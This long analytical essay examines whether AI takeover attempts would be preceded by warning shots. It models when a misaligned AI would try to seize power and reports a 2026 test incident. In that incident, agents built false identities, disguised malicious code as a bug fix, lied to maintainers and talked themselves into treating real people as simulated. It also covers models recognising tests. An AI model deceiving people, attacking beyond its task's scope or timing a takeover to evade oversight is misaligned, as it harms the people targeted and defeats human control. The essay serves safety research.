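These estimates assume that progress is continuous and that the problem is still unsolved when AIs capable of each level of damage are doing a significant amount of work. Shah gave the 20% mainly because it seemed wrong to rule out such an attempt. The lower levels are no longer entirely hypothetical, since AI agents acted against real people during a British test in July 2026.

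By the end, the three disagreed more about lesser incidents than about takeover attempts. Hubinger expected no harmful deception before a takeover, and Kokotajlo thought this plausible even with smooth progress, but Shah did not. Kokotajlo also doubted that lesser incidents would make institutions much more careful, while Shah expected a major increase in caution unless people were already very cautious.

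### When an AI would try

Kokotajlo's argument can be written as a simple model. The calculations in this part and the next are new. Let s be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. Suppose the AI values success at V, failure at F and waiting at W. Trying is better than waiting if

sV + (1 − s)F > W

which means that

s > (W − F)/(V − F)

The right-hand side is the AI's threshold. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the threshold is W, the value of waiting. An AI that can expect a 90% chance of success later has no reason to accept worse odds now.

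If every attempt succeeds with probability s, it takes 1/s attempts on average to get a success. One of those is the success itself, so the average number of failures beforehand is

1/s − 1 = (1 − s)/s

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (s) | Average failures before the first success | Chance that the first attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
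| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

An AI that waits for a 90% chance will therefore usually give no warning in the form of a failed attempt.

The formula overstates the number of failures if AIs keep improving between attempts. In a note to *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that successive systems may each be more likely to succeed at a takeover, with no single moment at which an AI becomes able to do it. Suppose each generation has double the time horizon of the last, and the hazard rate is constant within each attempt. Each doubling then changes the success rate to its square root. Starting from 0.1%, eight generations would have success rates of about 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42%, 65%, 81%, 90% and 95%. The next table assumes that each generation tries once if its chance of success is above the threshold, and that humans do nothing in response to failures.

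| Lowest chance at which an AI will try | First generation to try | Its chance of success | Average failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2nd | 3% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3rd | 18% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5th | 65% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 8th | 95% | 0.05 |

If AIs attempt a takeover only when their chance of success is at least 90%, the first seven generations make no attempt, although the seventh would have succeeded almost nine times in ten. Even reckless AIs, which try with a 3% chance, fail only two or three times on average, because their successors improve so quickly. Smooth progress in ability is thus compatible with few warnings or none, as Kokotajlo said. The important questions are how high the threshold would be and how accurately an AI could tell that it had reached it.

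### What would bring attempts forward

An AI might overestimate its chances of a successful takeover. Like an evaluator, it would find the odds of a long plan hard to judge, because small errors in estimating each step become large errors about the whole plan. If a takeover takes 32 independent steps, an AI that estimates a 0.33% failure rate per step will believe it has a 90% chance of success. Its actual chance is 72% if the true failure rate is 1%, and 38% if the true rate is 3%, in which case the first attempt will probably fail.

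An AI also cannot rehearse a full takeover. It would need good situational awareness, which means knowing what it is, where it is running and whether it is being tested, and it would have to predict how humans and other AIs would respond. Kokotajlo's third skill may therefore be one of the last to develop. But an AI that knows its estimates are unreliable can leave a wide margin for error if it loses little by waiting.

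Differences between AIs make an early attempt more likely. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of badly overestimating itself and trying too soon. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI tries too soon is about 40% with ten AIs and over 99% with a hundred. If all hundred are copies that reason alike, the chance stays at about 5%. One comment under Hubinger's post points out that if developers train many specialised models in different ways, any one of them can produce a warning shot.

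We don't know how alike rival AIs would be. Another comment compares them to the fighter planes of the Second World War, which had much the same basic design but differed in ways that mattered in combat. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, because it developed two different types of atomic bomb at once, and both worked. Even AIs with the same design might not have the same abilities. In Zhao, Qin and colleagues' experiments, only some of the models that differed solely in their random seed learned to add long numbers. Similar AIs might also differ in how well they judge their own chances of success.

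Fear of modification could have an even larger effect, because it lowers the value of waiting. Suppose an AI could eventually reach a 95% chance of success, but its goals survive until then with probability r. Waiting gives it a 0.95r chance of succeeding with its current goals intact. If r is 90%, the AI should wait until an immediate attempt has about an 86% chance of success. If r is 10%, it should try at any chance above 9.5%. In the table of generations, an r of 10% moves the first attempt from the seventh generation to the third, where it fails about four times in five.

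Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so r would be low for an AI that cared only about its own particular goals, but high if its successors inherited those goals. Shah asked why misaligned goals should be the same from one model to the next. Hubinger answered that many AIs will be exact copies, that a misaligned AI could influence the training of its successor, that further training of an existing model tends to preserve its goals, and that similar training methods tend to produce similar goals. The first reason explains why copies in use at the same time would share goals, but it does little to explain why successive generations would. The other reasons are plausible but speculative, and the case for expecting no failed attempts depends heavily on them.

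### Small deceptions and large ones

Lesser forms of deception could still serve as warnings. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that such behaviour is partly predictable, because a new ability is likely to appear if it would help a model do better in training, and complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow. Steinhardt thought both principles pointed to more deception, and noted that language models already showed simple forms of it. He defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns as much reward or more. This definition does not require intent, so it includes a chatbot that flatters its users. Ethan Perez and colleagues had already found that larger models were more inclined to repeat a user's views, and that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated.

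Steinhardt expected this to get worse. With more feedback from supervisors, a model can learn their blind spots, and in longer conversations it can adapt to the person it is talking to. A model with internet access could fabricate evidence, for instance by posting an answer on a forum under a false name and then citing it.

Blatant deception would probably arrive more suddenly. In Steinhardt's example, supervisors rate answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that the supervisor detects gets 1. By the formula for the threshold, deception pays only if it goes unnoticed more than

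(6 − 1)/(6.5 − 1) = 91%

of the time. A model that could fool its supervisors 90% of the time would never try, and one that could do so 92% of the time always would. Steinhardt added that the real change would be smoother, because some questions are easier to lie about than others, and deception would appear on those first.

The penalty for detection determines how early a weak version appears. If supervisors still gave 5.5 points to flattery they saw through, flattery would be worthwhile at a success rate of only 50%. If they deducted 50 points for a detected lie instead of 5, lying would be worthwhile only above 99%. Harsh penalties reduce the number of lies, but the remaining lies are the ones supervisors are least likely to catch.

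This partly reconciles Shah's and Kokotajlo's views. An AI loses little when mild deception fails, so people should see plenty of clumsy examples. It would probably lose everything in a failed takeover, so that is the act it has most reason to delay. Embezzlement and sabotage fall in between, and whether an AI would try them early depends on what it wants and how severely humans would respond.

Steinhardt's model also leaves out how an AI would learn that deception benefits it. If it learns by trial and error, it must sometimes deceive and fail during training, where developers could see it. For successful deception to appear suddenly, the AI must be able to work out its odds of success without having tried.

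### Yudkowsky and Soares on an AI a tenth of the way there

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates halting frontier AI development, expect even less from warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence need not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

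The same is true of long tasks, since an AI that gets 90% of steps right almost never completes 32 in a row. The comparison with the Moon works less well for attempts that fail partway. An AI that completes nine steps of an attack may have broken into several computers and would leave evidence behind. Weak AIs will therefore rarely complete an attack, but their failed attempts, if they make any, could still provide a lot of warning.

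Yudkowsky and Soares think that the AIs that matter most won't attempt a takeover early. They argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let humans stop it at the last second, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. This is almost true by definition for an AI that is sure to win, but it applies less to the AIs in between, which might have a 20% or 60% chance of winning and a reason to hurry.

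Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) argues that humanity gets more than one chance if progress is continuous, and that accidents and harmful uses will become more serious long before AIs can kill everyone. If things end badly, in Barak's view, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the review that gradual movement does not remove the gap between the time when people can learn from failures and the time when a failure kills them. He and Soares illustrate the gap with a co-worker called Bob. Someone planning to make Bob dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

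Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, each more capable and with more real power than the last. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak found very unlikely.

The arithmetic of long tasks supports Barak here, because an AI that wants to stay hidden must avoid revealing its intentions in every conversation. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing them in each conversation, it would slip about 100 times in a million conversations. To have a 90% chance of never slipping in that many, it would need a rate below one in nine million. However, an AI that simply does its job until the right moment may have nothing to hide in most conversations. A slip is also useful only if somebody recognises it among the many odd things that models write.

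*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a different reason to expect some warning. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so training selects strongly against any AI that hides its abilities. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, for example, earlier AIs will have done something only slightly less impressive.

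This is a good reason to expect early evidence of ability, but not of intention. Christiano agrees that AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. On this view, humans might see each component skill improve without seeing an AI try to use all the skills together against humans.

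### Several AIs acting without a plan

The threshold model describes a single decision-maker, but Carlsmith also considers takeovers that involve several. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes four situations by who would have to act for humans to lose power.

| What it would take for humans to lose power | Carlsmith's view of how to avoid it |
|---|---|
| One AI acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
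| Several AIs coordinate | Harder, because stopping one AI may require relying on others, but humans could limit how AIs communicate |
| Several AIs seek power at around the same time without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication does not prevent it |
| Several AIs seek power over a long period without coordinating | Easier, because humans have time to notice and correct each case |

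The last situation would give the most warning. If one AI escapes and copies itself, and a second does the same in another country six months later, humans may have dealt with the first by then, but they probably won't have if the gap is only a few days.

Carlsmith also describes how one attempt could prompt others. An AI that sees a rebellion begin might join hoping to share the gains, or because it expects tighter controls if the rebellion fails. A war or natural disaster could also give many AIs a reason to act at once. So a weak attempt is a useful warning only if humans can contain it before other AIs respond.

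### Which premises carry the argument

For the first takeover attempt to succeed with no harmful deception beforehand, the AI must want something that lesser crimes would not help it get, hide this for as long as necessary, judge its chances well, and be in a position to wait. Every other AI capable of a serious attempt must also hold back. The argument for this outcome therefore also needs several premises to all be true. If these five were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only 33% of the time.

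Multiplying the premises' probabilities is probably too reassuring, because the premises are not independent. An AI good enough to judge its chances will probably also be good at hiding, and if all AIs are copies and one is patient, the rest will be too. The last two premises still seem the weakest at present. Companies train competing models and replace them often, which gives an AI with unusual goals a reason to act early and creates many chances for some AI to misjudge. Those two premises would become more plausible if a single model came to dominate, or if AIs did most of the work of training their successors.

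Without the premise about lesser crimes, one can still conclude that the first attempt at a full takeover may succeed, even though smaller deceptions came before it. This conclusion is weaker but easier to defend, and Shah and Kokotajlo both accepted that such a case could happen. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

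### Whether people would notice

Weak takeover attempts serve as warning shots only if people recognise them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many signs have already drawn little reaction. Models have cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried to blackmail or escape from their operators in laboratory tests. They recall that in 2010 some people thought the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. When AIs did these things, the cases were rare and contrived, and the AI could always have been playing a role. After such cases, a slightly more competent attempt no longer seems newsworthy.

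Gradual progress can make this worse, because each incident resembles the one before it. A sudden jump leaves less time to respond but is harder to overlook.

Kokotajlo at first assumed that somebody would have to die or lose millions of dollars for a failure to be useful evidence. Shah thought that failures found during training could be enough to bring experts into agreement, and that politicians would respond to expert agreement and a simple explanation. Shah's example was a video of an AI in a boat-racing game that scored points in an unintended way. Specialists thought the lesson was obvious, but the video appeared in many presentations and helped make the problem known.

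People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19, where even the possibility of a laboratory origin did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. In 2019 Christiano put the chance of humanity rising to such a challenge at about even, but he became less confident after the pandemic.

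The comparison with COVID-19 is imperfect because researchers still dispute how the pandemic began, whereas records might show clearly what an AI did. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a minor disaster could lead to strong action if officials already had a plan. Their example is the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some officials had already wanted.

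### Whether fixing weak versions helps with the strong one

Even a warning that everyone recognises may not show developers how to prevent the next failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast NASA's engineers with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

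Retraining may also remove evidence of a problem without fixing it. Suppose that 30 of 100 models have hidden goals and a test exposes 24 of them. If retraining corrects half of the 24 and teaches the other half to pass the test, the number of failures drops from 24 to zero, but the number of models with hidden goals drops only from 30 to 18.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they cannot solve the alignment problem. This approach would work well for an AI that is bad at hiding its misalignment or has little reason to hide it. It would work less well for an AI that passes safety tests because it recognises them, unless developers can examine its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

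In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test how an AI behaves when a takeover is impossible, but they cannot safely test how it behaves when one is possible, which is what they need to know. Carlsmith does not think this makes the task hopeless, since people trust close friends who have never had the chance to kill them, and engineers landed on the Moon on the first try.

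Carlsmith proposes making AIs follow instructions in safe situations and preventing them from faking good behaviour there. Other things could still go wrong when a takeover becomes possible, but the AI would not be trying to hide them, and developers could study similar changes in safe settings. Weak versions would help with both parts by giving developers real examples of faking to test their methods on. However, fewer situations are safe as AIs become more capable. For example, an AI that is very good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

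According to a comment on Barak's review, this research would be especially hard if scheming AIs could hide reliably at a much lower level of ability than they need to take over. Developers could then study only AIs that hide badly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide well. If AIs learned to hide in the third generation of the earlier example and first acted in the eighth, developers would be unable to study schemers that hide well for five doublings of the time horizon. At the pace of 131 days per doubling that METR measured for the period since 2023, that is about 22 months.

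## AI agents that acted against real people during a British test in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people, without being told to, during a routine test at AISI. The agents were attempting hacking exercises on two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs with access to the live internet and their developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations.

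| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives little information about any one of those five models, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with a 10% chance of misbehaving in any given run would get through nine runs without misbehaving 39% of the time.

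In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it disguised the code as a bug fix and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced it with a new malicious version and claimed to have corrected a mistake. A human maintainer refused the change.

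One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found no resulting harm.

### Which skills the agents had

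The attack could succeed only if the agent could plan a long deception, persuade a stranger to accept the code, and understand its situation well enough to pick a useful target.

Planning was the strongest of these component skills. The agent kept up its effort over many steps, changed its approach when challenged and considered starting again under a new name. Persuasion failed, though AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt would fail. If maintainers had a 2% chance of accepting such code, and each project decided independently, an agent that approached 100 projects would have an 87% chance of getting it into at least one.

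The agent also misunderstood its situation. According to iTnews, it picked its targets because of coincidental matches with the exercise, and the developers had no connection to the exercise. Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, this presumably wouldn't have helped the agent finish its task. But the same mistake led it to attack a real person. Lacking a component skill usually makes a dangerous act less likely to succeed, but in this case it made an attempt more likely.

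### Whether the agents knew that the people were real

In August, AISI was not certain when the agents understood that their actions had real effects. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the Mythos 5 agent judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in simulation for AISI. They took the agent's summary of its earlier work, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the people were real or unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

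When the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But with all 16 clarifications, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

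Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they lack the information about the model's training needed to confirm this.

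So the agent stated that its target was simulated without properly weighing the evidence it had against this. As with Wang and colleagues' maths problems, success on a part tested separately did not ensure success on the whole. A model can correctly answer a direct question about its situation and still not use that answer while working on a task.

### Persuasion measured by itself

Based on separate tests of persuasion, the agent would have seemed to have a good chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 text conversations. AI moved people's agreement with a policy by 13.9 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, while elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points more. In a fundraising experiment, AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and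 professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Much of the advantage came from the amount of information AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

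A maintainer can ignore a long message and examine the code instead, so an AI that is good at changing opinions may be much worse at getting code approved. The fading of opinion changes matters less here, because an attacker needs only one approval.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly persuade people in everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different conditions. In one, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

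Covert persuasion requires both that the subject comes up and that the argument works. For 40% of the covert group, the subject never came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, and the subject's absence explains only part of this difference. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw the subject mentioned, it averaged 0.057 among them, about a sixth of the open effect. A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a whole conversation.

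### Situational awareness measured by itself

Measurements of situational awareness disagree more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence conflicted. Models can describe their training and recognise tests, but they may recognise the tests only because they have memorised public ones. The paper rates the claim that current models have situational awareness as weakly implausible.

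The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, says that models increasingly identify tests and behave differently in them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it thought its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

The disagreement may come partly from studies measuring different things. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses one task in which a model identifies its stage of development, such as testing or deployment, and another in which it detects whether it is being monitored. Neither task requires the model to tell a real person from a simulated one, which Mythos 5 failed to do.

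Simulated tests also can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of assuming that everything is simulated. A model that always assumed this would be right in every simulation but wrong about the maintainer, who was real. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which was true. To interpret such a figure, evaluators also need to know how often a model writes this in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement of 0.76% for the company's internal traffic.

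### A test of the whole attack

Nobody appears to have published a test that measures planning, persuasion and situational awareness together on real people. The closest is a simulation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that others rely on. The researchers gave models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and recorded how far each run went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Another AI played the software's maintainers, so the test can't show whether the models would have persuaded a human.

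Järviniemi and colleagues ran the test on eight models in 100 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
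| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, Opus 5.5 mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be difficult. A model that holds back because of difficulty may start attacking once its abilities improve, and the rate did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Souly and colleagues found that many runs ended when the agent failed to create a false account, so progress on that one step could raise the final rate considerably.

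Clearer instructions reduced unsanctioned actions. In ten scenarios that were especially likely to provoke an attack, GPT-6 Astra took such actions in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

### How many runs reveal a rare behaviour

Mythos 5's behaviour was common enough in this exercise to show up in 43 runs. A rarer behaviour could easily have escaped notice. If it occurs in a fraction a of runs, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is

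1 − (1 − a)^N

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 122 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 71% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

An evaluator needs about 3/a runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability a in each run. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, that is about 3,000 runs.

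Reviewers must also recognise the behaviour. If they catch a fraction *d* of cases, *a* in the formula becomes *a* × *d*. With *d* at 50%, the chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand behaviour in 122 runs falls from 11% to 6%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a review can miss a case. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January.

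Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that figure is little help in predicting how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity, because all four incidents happened in hacking tests that had mistakenly been connected to the internet, and most of the other transcripts probably came from very different situations. The rate depends on the situation, so even a million runs of one exercise may reveal little about another.

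### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on some requests being much more likely than others to produce a bad answer. A request that gets an acceptable answer once may get a bad one if someone repeats it thousands of times, so they estimated each request's chance of producing a bad answer instead of recording only the result of one try.

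Let Q(n) be the chance for the riskiest request one would expect among n requests. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, this chance grows as

Q(n) = e^(−Cn^(−k))

where C and k are constants. Hu and colleagues used a curve of the same shape to forecast success from model size. Jones and colleagues fitted it to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to larger numbers. The table gives an invented example.

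| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures, but could still forecast that a much larger set would include some fairly risky requests.

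The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 such requests, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

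They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test made the bad answer more likely than not. The simpler method was off by 18 percentage points.

Multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does over hundreds of steps, and estimating small probabilities for such long runs would take a lot of computation. The method also depends on later requests resembling the tested ones. It could help forecast how often a careless agent will overstep in familiar situations. It would not work for an AI that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to take over, because the test would not include one.

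### An early warning or a side effect of the task

A hopeful reading is that weak versions of these dangerous abilities appeared first and people caught them. A maintainer stopped the attack, and AISI published an account within days. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and checks that exercises are solvable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In October, AISI (2026) described extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

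The earliest of Anthropic's incidents, a weak version of the same problem, happened six months before AISI's but gave no warning because nobody noticed it until August. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which it later called a "warning shot". AISI's agents began acting against real people four days after that disclosure. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues list three incident notices and nine further reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had published by September.

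On the other reading, these incidents are weak evidence about an AI that waits for a chance to take over. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete within its scope, though agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. No agent tried to break out of the test environment. An agent that cares only about finishing an exercise loses little if a deception fails, so it has no reason to wait until deception is likely to succeed.

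The incident supports Shah's expectation that lesser deceptions would come before a takeover attempt, but it does not test Kokotajlo's argument about AIs with larger ambitions. It also shows that an agent can deceive people and plan a long attack without such ambitions, so developers have reason to fix this behaviour whether Shah or Kokotajlo is right.

It may become harder to tell whether developers have fixed the tendency to attack. In AISI's simulations, Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. If most of it comes from recognising the test, weak versions of the behaviour could disappear from tests while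 the tendency remains.
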